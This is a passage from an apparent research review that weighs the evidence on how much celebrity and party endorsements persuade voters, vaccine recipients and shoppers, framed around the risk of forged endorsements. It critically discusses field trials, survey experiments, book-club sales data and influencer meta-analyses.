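Larsen and colleagues reported a one-tailed P value of 0.097, which is the probability of an estimate at least this high if the advertisement had no effect. A two-tailed test, which also counts equally extreme low estimates, would give about 0.19. They justified the one-tailed test by arguing that the advertisement was very unlikely to have put anyone off the vaccine. The Pennsylvania experiment gives some reason to doubt this, and so does *Endorsements vs. information*, which reports survey experiments during the pandemic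 where partisan endorsers often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated.

A more serious criticism is that the estimate of 103 does not come from the analysis the team had registered in advance, as Zelizer and Gelman (2024) point out in *Their signal-to-noise ratio was low*. After the campaign, Larsen and colleagues added an adjustment for county population and chose a longer period than they had planned. Zelizer and Gelman did not reanalyse the data, but the working-paper version of *Counter-stereotypical Messaging and Partisan Cues* (Larsen, Hetherington and colleagues, 2022) reports the alternatives. The intervals below are calculated from its standard errors.

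| Period | Adjusted for population? | Extra vaccinations per county | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before to five days after | No | −1.4 | 68.1 | −135 to 132 |
| Two weeks before to five days after | Yes | 43.4 | 39.9 | −35 to 122 |
| One month before to one month after | No | 9.8 | 139.6 | −264 to 283 |
| One month before to one month after | Yes | 102.6 | 78.7 | −52 to 257 |

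The adjustment for population is easy to defend. By chance, the average treated county had about 3,200 fewer residents than the average control county, and larger counties were adding more vaccinations, about 275 more over the period for every additional 10,000 residents. Size alone would therefore have left the treated counties about 88 vaccinations behind, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the unadjusted estimate of 9.8 and the adjusted estimate of 102.6. The choice of a longer period is more questionable. The team had registered an intention to explore longer periods, and people may well have taken a week or two to get an appointment. But the longer period more than doubles the adjusted estimate, and the team chose it after looking at the daily difference between the two groups of counties, when they could already see which choice would give the larger number.

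All four intervals include zero. A gain of 104,036 would also mean one extra vaccination for about every 58 people who saw the advertisement, which viewers watched to the end only 12 percent of the time. That would be extraordinary for online advertising. Larsen and colleagues cite a review of 40 field experiments on political campaigning in which the average persuasive effect was zero. The trial is compatible with a useful effect, but it would be unwise to base a forecast for forged endorsements on a price of one dollar per person persuaded. Gelman notes that a health department might still reasonably run such an advertisement despite this uncertainty.

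The team also compared the effect in counties with higher and lower support for Trump. In the half of the sample where Trump had received more than about 69 percent of the 2016 vote, the working paper's estimate is −27 vaccinations per county (standard error 46). In the other half it is about 233. The gap of 260 has a standard error of 154, so it could be chance. Less pro-Trump counties are larger, but size alone doesn't explain the gap, because a similar gap appears in the percentage of residents vaccinated.

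Trump's strongholds did not respond most to his endorsement of the vaccine, though they should have if people had followed him out of loyalty. Larsen and colleagues suggest that people there faced more pressure from neighbours to refuse it, and note that some of Trump's crowds booed when he recommended it. His endorsement may have persuaded undecided people but not those whose friends already saw refusal as a matter of principle.

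The trial also did not establish that the advertisement worked because the endorsement was surprising. It did not test a second advertisement with a doctor or an unknown speaker, and Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that they may simply have made a good advertisement. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?*, a survey trial among unvaccinated Americans in April 2021, compared several recommenders. It found only weak evidence that a Trump endorsement helped, and no clear advantage over all the alternatives.

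### The celebrity's own voice

An experiment in Indonesia comes closer to separating the effect of the endorser from that of the message. In 2015 and 2016, Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?*, recruited 37 celebrities and 9 organisations, with a combined 11 million or so Twitter followers, who let the researchers post messages about childhood immunisation from their accounts. The researchers drew the messages at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved. The account holders could choose a formal or casual style but could not edit the text. They could also veto a message, but none did.

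The celebrities therefore did not write the words that appeared under their names. They had agreed to this, unlike the targets of a forgery, but their followers still saw a message that seemed to come from someone they knew, as they would with a successful forgery.

Some messages went out as the celebrity's own. Others came first from one of about a thousand ordinary users, mostly students, and the celebrity then retweeted them. The design works because Twitter at the time showed readers only who had written a message and who had last retweeted it. Suppose a student writes a message, a singer retweets it, and Dewi, a fan of the singer, retweets it in turn. Dewi's followers see the student's name and Dewi's, but not the singer's. If the message had gone out as the singer's own, they would have seen the singer's name. Any difference in how they respond to the two versions should come from knowing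 that the singer was involved.

They liked or retweeted the message 72 percent more often when they could see the celebrity's name. One weakness of this comparison is that fans chose which messages to pass on, and may have passed a celebrity's own messages to a different sort of follower. The researchers therefore had some participants retweet messages selected at random. The effect in this smaller group was at least as large but much less certain (P = 0.119).

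Direct followers saw the celebrity's name whether a message appeared to be the celebrity's own or was relayed from someone else, so comparing their responses tests the effect of authorship. They liked or retweeted a message three times as often when it appeared to be the celebrity's own. Alatas and colleagues combine the two results and attribute about two thirds of the whole celebrity effect to authorship. That share is rough, because the calculation mixes two audiences and the 72 percent already includes some effect of authorship. The threefold difference doesn't depend on that calculation, and it implies that a fabricated statement in a celebrity's own voice would spread further than a fabricated report that the celebrity supports something.

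Naming a health authority as the source of a claim reduced retweets by 27 percent (P = 0.048). Alatas and colleagues suggest that people share information partly to show that they can recognise what is reliable, and that a cited source takes away that opportunity. Whatever the reason, endorsements spread better without a cited source, which is an advantage for people making unsourced claims.

Likes and retweets mainly affect exposure. To find out whether people accepted the message, the researchers randomly scheduled some celebrities to post before a telephone survey of 2,441 Twitter users and others after it. Users who happened to follow more of the early group had seen more of the campaign by the time they were called. About 15 extra messages made people 21 percent more likely to have heard of the campaign's slogan, but since fewer than 8 percent knew it, the gain is under 2 percentage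 points. The share who knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines rose by 4 percent, or a little over 2 points. Domestic production matters to Muslims who want to be sure that a vaccine is halal. Three other questions about immunisation showed no improvement.

The survey found no effect on people's decisions about immunising their own children, though the sample was too small to exclude a substantial one. But people who had seen more messages reported more immunisations among neighbours, friends and relatives. This could mean that the campaign changed behaviour, or only that it made people notice and talk about immunisation more. The estimated gains in knowledge also depend on the analysis. *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported a 12 percent improvement instead of 4 percent, and a 23 percent rise instead of 5 percent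 in knowing whether neighbours had recently immunised their children.

### Conditions a forger can choose

The endorsements that seem to have worked in these studies came from endorsers the audience trusted, and many people were undecided or knew little about the choice. Primary voters were choosing between similar candidates, and only 38.5 percent of the Indonesians surveyed before the campaign knew that vaccines were free. Often the endorsement was also surprising, as with Winfrey's first political endorsement, a conservative newspaper's support for a Democrat, and Trump's praise of the vaccine. The Indonesian celebrities were an exception, since they already commented on public issues occasionally.

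Genuine endorsements seldom meet all these conditions, because trusted people rarely say the opposite of what their followers expect. Researchers have also had good reason to study the striking cases. The estimates are therefore probably too high for a typical celebrity endorsement. They may fit forgeries better, because a forger can choose the most persuasive speaker and message and target a contest in which voters are still undecided.

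A forger can't control how the supposed endorser responds. Winfrey could have withdrawn her support at any time in the eight months before the first vote, and she didn't. Anyone who doubted the YouTube advertisement could click through to Trump's full interview, and the Indonesian messages came from the celebrities' real accounts. A forged endorsement has no such backing, and its effect may last only until the person it depicts denies it.

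## Survey experiments on celebrity and party endorsements

Field studies can only use endorsements that actually occur, so they rarely separate the effect of the speaker from that of the occasion. In a survey experiment, researchers choose the endorser, the claim and the audience. They can also falsely attribute a position to a person or party, which comes close to testing a forged endorsement, though without AI. But they usually measure only how people answer a few minutes later.

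### Taylor Swift on library books and voting

*Taylor Swift's political endorsement* (Dolan, 2024) describes a survey of 770 students at a large university in the American Midwest, which David Jackson, Anthony Nownes and Thomas Norton conducted in the summer of 2023. One group read that parents and teachers should have an equal say in choosing books for high school libraries. The other read that the singer Taylor Swift believed this. Dolan calls the endorsement hypothetical, but the students read it as a plain statement of Swift's view, much as they would a forged quotation.

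Of the students who saw Swift's name, 39.9 percent disagreed with the statement, compared with 46.9 percent of the others. Agreement was similar (36.8 and 35.8 percent), but more of those who saw her name were neutral (23.3 and 17.3 percent). If the groups were equal in size, the 95 percent interval for the drop in disagreement is about 0 to 14 points. Swift's name may have reduced opposition somewhat, but there is little sign that it increased support.

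Jackson had expected a larger effect, and thought that accounting for the students' feelings about Swift would probably have revealed one. But Swift's name might well have less effect on the general public, because nearly half of these students called themselves liberal, and political scientists writing in Fortune (2026) report that Democrats view Swift far more favourably than Republicans do, even after adjusting for age and gender.

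In The Hill's *Study shows Taylor Swift's endorsement may turn off voters Harris needs*, Allyson Shortle, Brooklyn Walker and Mark Harvey describe a national survey experiment they ran with just over 1,000 people in August 2024, weeks before Taylor Swift endorsed Kamala Harris for president. About half saw a picture of Swift urging people to vote, and the rest saw the same picture with an appeal to vote for Democrats. Among fans who had not chosen a candidate, the average intention to vote was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the neutral appeal and 0.40 after the partisan one. Fans who had chosen a candidate and non-fans showed no significant difference.

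The researchers concluded that a partisan endorsement might lead some undecided fans not to vote. But everyone in the experiment saw an appeal from Swift, so the gap could also exist because the neutral appeal made undecided fans more eager to vote.

They did not report how many undecided fans took part, but Change Research's *In Her Political Era*, a February 2024 survey of 1,534 registered voters, allows a rough estimate. Just over a tenth of voters called themselves "Swifties", and a tenth of Swift's fans were unsure how they would vote in a race between Joe Biden and Trump. In a sample of 1,000, those proportions give about ten undecided fans. Counting everyone with a favourable view of Swift as a fan would give about 37, or 18 for each picture. A gap between groups that small justifies running a larger study but not expecting the same result.

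### What 400 people per group can detect

Grow Progress, a firm that sells message tests, ran a larger trial in October 2024, described in its *Celebrity Political Endorsements*. The firm randomly divided 4,023 American adults into ten groups. Nine groups each watched a different celebrity endorse a presidential candidate, and the tenth watched a placebo video. Six of the celebrities, including Beyoncé, Eminem and Bruce Springsteen, backed Harris, and three, including the wrestler Hulk Hogan and the television host Dr. Phil, backed Trump. None of the nine videos had a measurable effect on how people planned to vote.

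The day after the election, Marketing Brew's *Why bother with celebrity endorsements?* (2024) concluded from the trial that such endorsements rarely affect voters' opinions. The trial is too small to support that conclusion because it had little statistical power, which is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Each group had about 400 people. If roughly half of them favoured each candidate, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference must reach about 7 points to be statistically significant. If an endorsement truly changed support by 7 points, the trial would detect the effect only about half the time, because chance would push the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. It would detect a true effect of 10 points about four times in five, the usual standard for reliable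 detection.

Small studies tend to miss modest effects or exaggerate them. A trial like this would have only about a one in seven chance of finding a statistically significant result if the endorsement's true effect were 3 points, roughly the estimated gain from Winfrey's endorsement of Obama. Any significant estimate would have to be at least 7 points, more than double the true effect.

The trial found some backlash. People who watched Beyoncé endorse Harris thought less of Harris, and people who watched Dr. Phil endorse Trump were 7 points less likely to view Trump favourably. Six of the nine videos seemed to lower opinions of Trump, four of them significantly. These results are weaker than they look because Grow Progress compared every video with the same placebo group. If that group happened to contain slightly more people who liked Trump than the other groups did, every video would appear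 to have hurt him, whoever was speaking.

Grow Progress drew its most striking conclusions from parts of the sample. It reported that Springsteen's video moved men 11 points towards Harris and moderates 10 points, and that Eminem's moved liberals 9 points. With about 200 men in each group, a difference among men has to reach nearly 10 points to be significant, so the result for men is only just significant. If moderates were a third of the sample, their threshold would be about 12 points in a simple comparison, and their 10-point result would not be significant. If men moved 11 points towards Harris and the whole sample didn't move, women must have moved about 11 points away from her, which would be odd.

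Chance alone would produce several findings of this kind. Nine videos and three questions make 27 comparisons, and repeating them for each of the at least eight subgroups the firm mentions adds at least 216 more. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 11 of 216 comparisons would look significant even if no video had affected anyone.

### Forged party endorsements of a welfare plan

Experiments on party endorsements have produced much larger effects. In *Party Over Policy*, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave strongly partisan American students what looked like a newspaper report on a proposed state welfare plan. Some read about a plan as generous as any in the country, which gave a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. Others read about a plan as harsh as any in the country, which gave $250 a month with a lifetime limit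 of 18 months.

In one version, the report also stated that 95 percent of House Democrats and only 10 percent of House Republicans supported the plan. In the other, the figures were reversed. Cohen had invented the report, the vote counts and the accompanying quotations from politicians, so the experiment tested forged party endorsements. Few of the students suspected anything.

Students followed their party almost regardless of what the plan contained. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals' average rating was 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives' average was 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. A separate group of liberals, who saw no party endorsement, rated the generous plan higher than the harsh one (4.75 versus 3.31). Other liberals rated a harsh plan with Democratic support higher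 than a generous one with Republican support (5.00 versus 3.20).

These students already knew what the plan contained, so they weren't using the endorsement to guess its contents. This suggests that they followed their party out of loyalty, although they could still have taken its support as evidence that the plan would work. In a later experiment, Cohen found that the endorsement changed what students assumed about the plan's factual qualities and which moral values they saw in it.

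Inattention doesn't explain the results either. Conservatives who learned the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details (9.8 and 10.1). Yet when Cohen asked students how much different factors had shaped their opinions, they rated the details of the plan 5.71 out of 7 and the views of a typical Democrat or Republican only 3.25. People's reports of whether an endorsement influenced them are therefore a poor measure of its effect.

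Cohen also found that an endorsement worked better when it was unexpected, a result he had not predicted. With Republican support, students rated the generous plan at 4.94 and the harsh one at 3.70. With Democratic support, they rated the harsh plan at 4.59 and the generous one at 3.88, though that difference could be due to chance. The pattern is consistent with the Bayesian argument about biased advisers and with Chiang and Knight's results for newspapers.

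The direction of Cohen's effects is more reliable than their size. The first experiment analysed 72 students, about nine for each combination of ideology, plan and endorsement. He picked students with strong party loyalties who also cared about welfare, and in his student pools at most 38 percent qualified as liberals and at most 17 percent as conservatives. The quotations gave students arguments as well as an endorsement. When Cohen removed the quotations and told 29 liberals only the percentages, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered its rating from 5.20 to 4.07. This drop is substantial, but smaller than the differences in the main experiment.

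Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, reached a similar conclusion using genuine statements. Because Trump had taken both conservative and liberal positions, they could test whether Republicans would follow him in either direction, and many did. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives were among the most likely to accept his position, even when it was liberal. A forger who attributes an uncharacteristic position to a party leader may therefore still persuade some of the leader's most loyal supporters.

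### What the audience already knows

In Barber and Pope's study, people who knew little about politics were also among those most likely to follow Trump. But Cohen found that students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as readily as other students. His test covered only 54 liberals and relied on their own ratings of their knowledge, so it could easily have missed a difference. Even a larger test with a better measure would be hard to interpret, because knowledgeable people also differ from others in education, interest in politics and party loyalty.

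Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, avoided this problem in two large experiments that separately tested the effects of policy information and effortful thinking. Information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder did not. The shortcut explanation does not easily account for this result. The information account fits better, since someone who already knows what a policy would do has less to learn from a leader's support for it.

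The kind of information matters too, which may explain why Cohen's students followed their party despite knowing the details. In a study described on an LSE blog (2019), Democrats accepted whichever tax their party backed, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Republicans likewise followed their party on preschool policy until they learned how it related to their values and which groups it would help. A statement about who gains and who loses is easier to use than a monthly payment in dollars, which may mean little to a student who doesn't know what other states pay.

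Kevin DeLuca, a political scientist who studies newspaper endorsements, applied the same reasoning to Swift in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2024), starting with what the audience already knows. By October 2024 American voters knew a lot about Harris and Trump, and many people in the Grow Progress trial, including people in the placebo group, had probably heard about the endorsements.

### Endorsers the audience dislikes

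*Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson 2012) describes a 2008 survey experiment in which participants learned where the presidential candidates John McCain and Barack Obama stood on policies. Their own party's candidate did not persuade them, but the other party's candidate pushed them toward the opposite position. In another experiment, President George W. Bush's endorsement also failed to persuade Republicans and turned Democrats against the policy. Naming the parties instead of the politicians did not have this effect.

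Later experiments suggest that this repulsion is less general. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people consider the other party's position when they also know their own party's position and can answer with an amount, not just for or against. Hertz (2021) repeated one such experiment, in which people named the minimum wage they wanted after learning what party leaders supported. People wanted 22 cents more for each extra dollar that their own party's leader supported, and the other party's leader had the same effect. Similar tests on security spending and an infrastructure bill showed no significant effect.

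People may use an opponent's position to guess their own side's, which would reconcile these results. A Republican who hears only that Obama supports a bill may assume that Republicans oppose it. Once she knows her party's position, she doesn't need to guess and can treat Obama's view as one more opinion.

Backlash is clearer in the case of vaccination. In October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, about two thirds of Americans in the control group of *Endorsements vs. information* intended to get one. An endorsement from Trump lowered intentions by 9.2 percentage points on average (standard error 2.6) and widened the gap between the parties. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a government expert on infectious disease, raised them by 5.5 points (standard error 2.4), with no difference between parties. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled the negative effect of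 Trump's.

Trump's endorsement did better with his own voters. In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump recommending the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts about it, or a control message. Those who saw Trump were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" as opposed to "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. This increase is relative, so if the control group had 20 "yes" answers for every 100 "no" answers, the Trump group would have 37. With about 130 people in each group, the true figure could be much smaller or larger. Sophia Pink and colleagues likewise found in 2021 that unvaccinated Republicans were more willing to get the vaccine after seeing Republican politicians endorse it than after seeing Democrats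 do so.

The same endorser can therefore help with one audience and do harm with another. In Change Research's survey, 37 percent of voters viewed Swift favourably and 30 percent unfavourably, so a forged endorsement from her might have little net effect if everyone saw it. A forger who could show it only to voters who like her would avoid much of the backlash.

### Arguments against the leader's position

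A forged endorsement from a party leader would be more dangerous if it also made followers less receptive to opposing arguments. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested whether leaders' positions have this effect in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), using 24 policy issues and 48 messages with arguments and evidence. More than 5,000 people who had voted for their party's presidential candidate in 2020 each gave opinions on five of the issues. Before answering, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against it, both, or neither.

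Rand and Tappin give waterboarding as an example in an account for MIT IDE, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some Trump voters read that a Senate report had found such interrogation techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. This argument had about as much effect on those who also learned that Trump had endorsed the techniques as on the others, though the researchers had expected it to have less. Knowing Trump's or Biden's position moved people towards it but didn't reduce the effect of the opposing message. This held across issues and demographic groups.

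This is much stronger evidence than Cohen's on whether partisans still listen to arguments, because it covers many issues and many more people. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reanalysed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that the results held up. The two findings are compatible, though. Partisans in the later study seem to have treated the leader's position and the argument as separate pieces of evidence and added them together, as a Bayesian would. If so, a good counter-argument would still work after a forged endorsement, but it would not remove the forgery's effect if it never mentioned the forgery. Participants in this experiment saw the leaders' positions without reasons, whereas a forged speech could include some.

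The choice of issue can change the result a good deal. *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (Tappin, 2023) combined earlier data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. It found that differences between issues alone were plausibly a third to two thirds as large as all the variation between published studies. An experiment on a single policy, such as Cohen's welfare plan, therefore can't provide a general estimate, however many people take part.

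### Party leaders and celebrities compared

Two other studies help make these effects comparable. In January 2021, Tappin and Hewitt showed American adults the real positions of Trump and Obama on five policies, such as auditing the Federal Reserve and taxing online purchases (*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*). *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* concerned proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and varied whether the messenger belonged to the participant's party. The last column of the table divides each effect by the length of the scale. The celebrity studies counted people instead of using a scale, so they have no figure in that column.

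| Study | Comparison | Effect | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen | Own party backs a welfare plan, or the other party does | 2.3 to 2.8 points on a 1–7 scale | 38–47% |
| Tappin and Hewitt | Both leaders' positions, or neither | About 0.5 points on a 1–7 scale | 8% |
| *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* | Messenger from own party, or from the other | About 0.4 points on a 0–10 scale | 4% |
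| Dolan (student experiment) | Swift's name on a library policy, or no name | 7 percentage points less disagreement, 1 point more agreement | – |
| Grow Progress | Celebrity video on the presidential race, or a placebo | No measurable change in vote, give or take about 7 percentage points | – |

Half a point on a seven-point scale is a better estimate of the effect of party cues than Cohen's figures, but it may still be too high, because Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. It also doesn't measure how many people changed sides. In the geoengineering experiment, sharing a party with the messenger raised trust in the messenger by 1.0 point among Republicans and 1.3 among Democrats, but raised support for the technology by only about 0.4 in both parties.

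When Tappin and Hewitt questioned 773 participants again three days later, about half of the effect remained. The remaining effect was no weaker among people who had not given an opinion the first time, so it didn't come just from people repeating their earlier answers. Tappin and Hewitt cite experiments with newspaper opinion articles in which about half of the effect lasted up to a month. Party cues may therefore fade faster than arguments, as the shortcut explanation predicts, although the two sets of experiments used different issues and participants. A forged endorsement that appeared three days before a vote could still have much of its effect on election day.

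Party leaders may appear more persuasive than celebrities in the table because of what they endorsed. The party experiments mostly used policies that few people had thought about, while the Grow Progress videos concerned two of the best-known people in the country. None of these studies tested endorsements of the same unfamiliar policy by both a party leader and a singer. Swift's name may have reduced opposition to a library policy, so a forged endorsement from her might influence more voters on a local ballot measure than in a presidential race.

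## Evidence from advertising and sales

Consumer research can measure how an endorsement affects behaviour because shops record purchases week by week, whereas a secret ballot hides how any individual votes. Most of this research, though, measures attention to an advertisement, liking for a product, or a stated intention to buy, all of which come before a purchase. The main difficulty with sales data is that companies choose when to hire a celebrity. They often do so while launching a product, buying advertising space and persuading shops to stock it, so sales may rise after the signing for reasons that have little to do with the celebrity.

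### Oprah's Book Club

Winfrey's book club avoids part of this problem. Americans bought about 12,000 copies of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* in the 12 weeks before she chose it in May 2004 and about 643,000 in the next 12 weeks, according to sales data that Garthwaite and Moore report. Sales of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* rose from 54,000 copies to 988,000 over similar periods.

Garthwaite (2014), in *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, analysed 25 of her selections from 2001 to 2010. Publishers did not pay Winfrey, had no say in her choices and could not predict her announcements, so they couldn't have planned a campaign around them. In simplified form, he estimated

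log(weekly sales) = book + week of the year + year + π(k)

where π(k) is the difference that goes with being k weeks from the announcement. Sales are then e^π times their usual level for that book and season. In the week after the announcement they were about 6,000 percent higher, which corresponds to a π of about 4.1. Half a year later they were still about 390 percent higher. They hadn't risen in the eight weeks beforehand, so Winfrey wasn't simply picking books that were already taking off.

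This design rules out publicity that publishers had arranged in advance, but not the publicity and distribution that followed. Winfrey presented each book on national television and later devoted an episode to it, and publishers sold special "Oprah" editions. These are benefits of her endorsement for a publisher, but a forged clip would bring little of them. Garthwaite also looked at a smaller book club on NBC's *Today* show and found a similar jump in sales that faded faster, though those books were newer and their sales were already rising. Both clubs combined a recommendation with television exposure, so comparing them can't separate the effect of trust in the host from the effect of hearing about a book.

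Some of the later sales depended on the books being good, so a worthless product with a forged endorsement would not get them. Sales of other titles by the chosen authors rose by about 53 percent in the first week, and the increase was nearly twice as large by the twelfth, when many buyers had had time to finish the endorsed book. Publishing executives told Garthwaite that they had noticed the same second increase.

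The percentages also make the effect on shoppers look larger than it was. Garthwaite found that Winfrey's endorsement worked best for obscure books, raising sales by about 12,000 percent for a book near the bottom of the range of earlier sales and 570 percent for one near the top. But converted from his logarithmic scale, earlier sales were about 150 copies a week for the first book and 3,300 for the second, so both increases come to roughly 18,000 extra copies a week. The number of extra buyers seems to have depended on the size of Winfrey's audience and hardly at all on how well known the book was.

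Likewise, *Anna Karenina* sold about 631,000 more copies than in the previous 12 weeks. If Winfrey's show had about 7.5 million regular viewers, as it did in 2008, and they bought all the extra copies, one each, then about 8 in 100 viewers bought the book. That is a remarkable response to a nineteenth-century Russian novel, but it is fewer people than the million or so voters Winfrey is thought to have won for Obama. Measured in numbers of people, her influence on shoppers and her influence on voters differ much less than a 54-fold rise in sales suggests.

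Oprah Winfrey's book club did not create many new readers. Total sales of adult fiction did not clearly rise after her announcements and may have fallen, with large declines in romances, mysteries and action novels. Garthwaite attributes this to her choices taking longer to read. They required about one more year of schooling than the popular novels they displaced, and the classics she chose required nearly four more. Her endorsements mostly changed which books people bought, much as an election endorsement may change which candidate people choose without increasing turnout.

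### Athletes, sales and share prices

Paid endorsements of established brands have far smaller proportional effects. Elberse and Verleun (2012), in *The Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements*, found that signing an athlete raised a brand's sales in absolute terms and relative to competing brands. The average gain was about 4 percent, according to the business professor Roberto (2011), in *Advertising*. Progressive Grocer's *How Athletic Endorsements Impact CPG Sales* reports the same figure from Elberse and the research firm Nielsen, who analyzed 347 deals by comparing sales six months after the signing with expected sales.

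Comparing a brand with its rivals removes the effect of market-wide changes, such as a craze for running, but not of the brand's own extra advertising or shelf space. Elberse and Verleun also found that sales jumped after an athlete's major victories. This is better evidence because a company can't decide when its athlete wins. But a victory also puts the athlete, and often the sponsor's logo, in front of millions of people, so the jump includes the effect of free publicity, as Winfrey's did. Later victories added less to sales than earlier ones, which would make sense if most of the people the athlete could win over had already switched.

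Share prices are a more indirect measure. Researchers compare a company's return around the announcement of an endorsement deal with the return they would expect from the wider market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of the deal's value. Elberse and Verleun found an average gain of 0.25 percent, according to the consumer-finance site WalletHub, but other studies of athletes' contracts found no significant gain. Garthwaite objects that investors often expect a deal before it is announced, in which case the price has already moved.

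Share prices are more informative when the news is a surprise. When the basketball player Michael Jordan announced his return from retirement in 1995, the companies he endorsed gained over $1 billion in market value, according to a study that Garthwaite and Moore cite. After the 2009 scandal over the golfer Tiger Woods's private life, three of his sports-related sponsors, including Nike and Gatorade, lost 4.3 percent of their stock value, or about $6 billion, UC Davis reported, while the consulting firm Accenture lost nothing. Christopher Knittel, one of the economists behind the Woods study, suggested that Accenture was probably paying Woods about as much as he earned for it, so the difference need not mean that an endorser must suit the product. Because a share price reflects the value of an endorsement after the endorser's fee, an endorser could persuade many customers without moving the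 price.

Sales of Nike golf balls provide a more direct test. Within 18 months of Woods's first endorsement, Nike's market share rose from 1.5 to 6.6 percent, while Titleist's fell from 24.9 to 21.8 percent, according to Econlife (2021). Those figures also reflect everything else Nike did to sell the balls. *Economic Value of Celebrity Endorsements* relates monthly golf ball sales to changes in Woods's ranking. Nike couldn't control how well he played, so if its sales rose when he played well, the extra sales were probably due to him rather than to Nike's other marketing.

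On this basis, the endorsement brought Nike 9.9 million additional sales and $103 million in additional profit from 2000 to 2010, and let it charge about 2.5 percent more. That profit, which excludes clothing, clubs and sales abroad, covered about 57 percent of the $181 million deal. Most of the estimate depends on a model of how golfers choose between brands. When Carnegie Mellon University announced an earlier version of the research, the figures were 4.5 million customers and $60 million in profit, in 1997 dollars. Inflation explains only part of the difference in profit.

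Woods also gave golfers some evidence about the ball by winning with it. Few endorsers can demonstrate a product this way. When Winfrey recommends a novel, or a singer recommends a candidate, the audience gets only the endorser's judgement.

### Liking without buying

The effects are much weaker in experiments, where researchers control what people see, so extra advertising and better distribution can't explain the results. In a meta-analysis of 46 celebrity endorsement experiments with 10,357 participants, the average effect over all outcomes was 0.04 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.17). Compared with no endorsement, a celebrity improved attitudes towards the product by 0.24 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.43). This means the average person who saw the celebrity would rate the product above about 59 percent of those who did not. There was no average effect on behaviour,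 mostly measured as stated intentions.

The effects varied widely around these averages. Celebrities had more effect on attitudes when they suited the product, as a tennis player suits a racket, and when the product was unfamiliar. Actors did better than models, musicians or television hosts. Celebrities who only appeared with a product were more effective than those who explicitly recommended it, perhaps because a recommendation reminds people that someone is trying to sell them something. Quality seals and awards were more effective than celebrities by 0.44 standard deviations, which suggests that forged approval from a testing body could help a product more than a forged celebrity endorsement.

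Research on social media influencers, who become famous through their posts, has produced similar results. *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (Moji Barari, Eisend and Pratap Jain, 2025) combined 135 experiments and found influencers more effective than celebrities or a brand's own posts. A smaller analysis of 23 experiments found no significant difference between influencers and celebrities. In 17 further experiments, influencers outperformed the brand's own advertising by just 0.16 standard deviations.

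*Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) covered 251 papers, including surveys and sales data. It reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The numbers in brackets show how many samples each estimate uses.

| Characteristic | Attitude | Intention to buy | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer fits the brand | 0.45 (24) | 0.45 (18) | 0.40 (2) | 0.00 (2) |
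| Followers identify with the influencer | 0.53 (34) | 0.54 (38) | 0.42 (3) | 0.08 (1) |
| Influencer interacts with followers | 0.42 (14) | 0.43 (11) | 0.51 (13) | 0.11 (3) |

None of the correlations with sales differs significantly from zero, but with so few samples, this is weak evidence that fit doesn't matter to sales. In one other sample, the correlation between sales and how enjoyable the posts were was 0.86. The larger correlations also call for caution, because people who already like a brand may say that its influencer suits it, and people who already buy the brand may be the ones who follow her.

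Trust seems to affect liking more than buying. Han and Balabanis (2023), in *Meta‐analysis of social media influencer impact*, stress credibility, trustworthiness and perceived expertise. When Pan and colleagues modelled several influences together, however, credibility was related to attitudes and to engagement such as likes and comments, but not significantly to the intention to buy. Followers who suspected that an influencer was trying to manipulate them found her less credible and liked the product less, but their intention to buy was not significantly lower. Telling people that a post was sponsored made no significant difference to any of these outcomes, perhaps because most followers already assume that someone has paid for it.

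One reason for the gap is that shoppers usually buy only the brand they like best. Someone who rates her usual shampoo 6 out of 7 and a rival 3 may raise the rival to 5 after seeing a favourite actor use it, but still buy her usual one. Many other people don't need the product. In a 2009 survey that Garthwaite cites, half of consumers said they noticed an endorsement only if they were already interested in that kind of product. People may also pay attention to the celebrity rather than the product. Barari and colleagues found that small and medium-sized influencers produced more engagement, while large ones had more effect on the intention to buy, so likes on a forged endorsement could be a poor measure of how many people it persuaded.

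### Does the endorser have to exist?

In the 2025 meta-analysis, Moji Barari and colleagues found that human influencers were more effective than virtual influencers, which are openly artificial. The experiment by Teigen and colleagues had a similar result, with arguments doing worse under an AI's name than under an average citizen's. This difference matters because forgers would gain little by imitating a real person if virtual influencers persuaded as well as people do.

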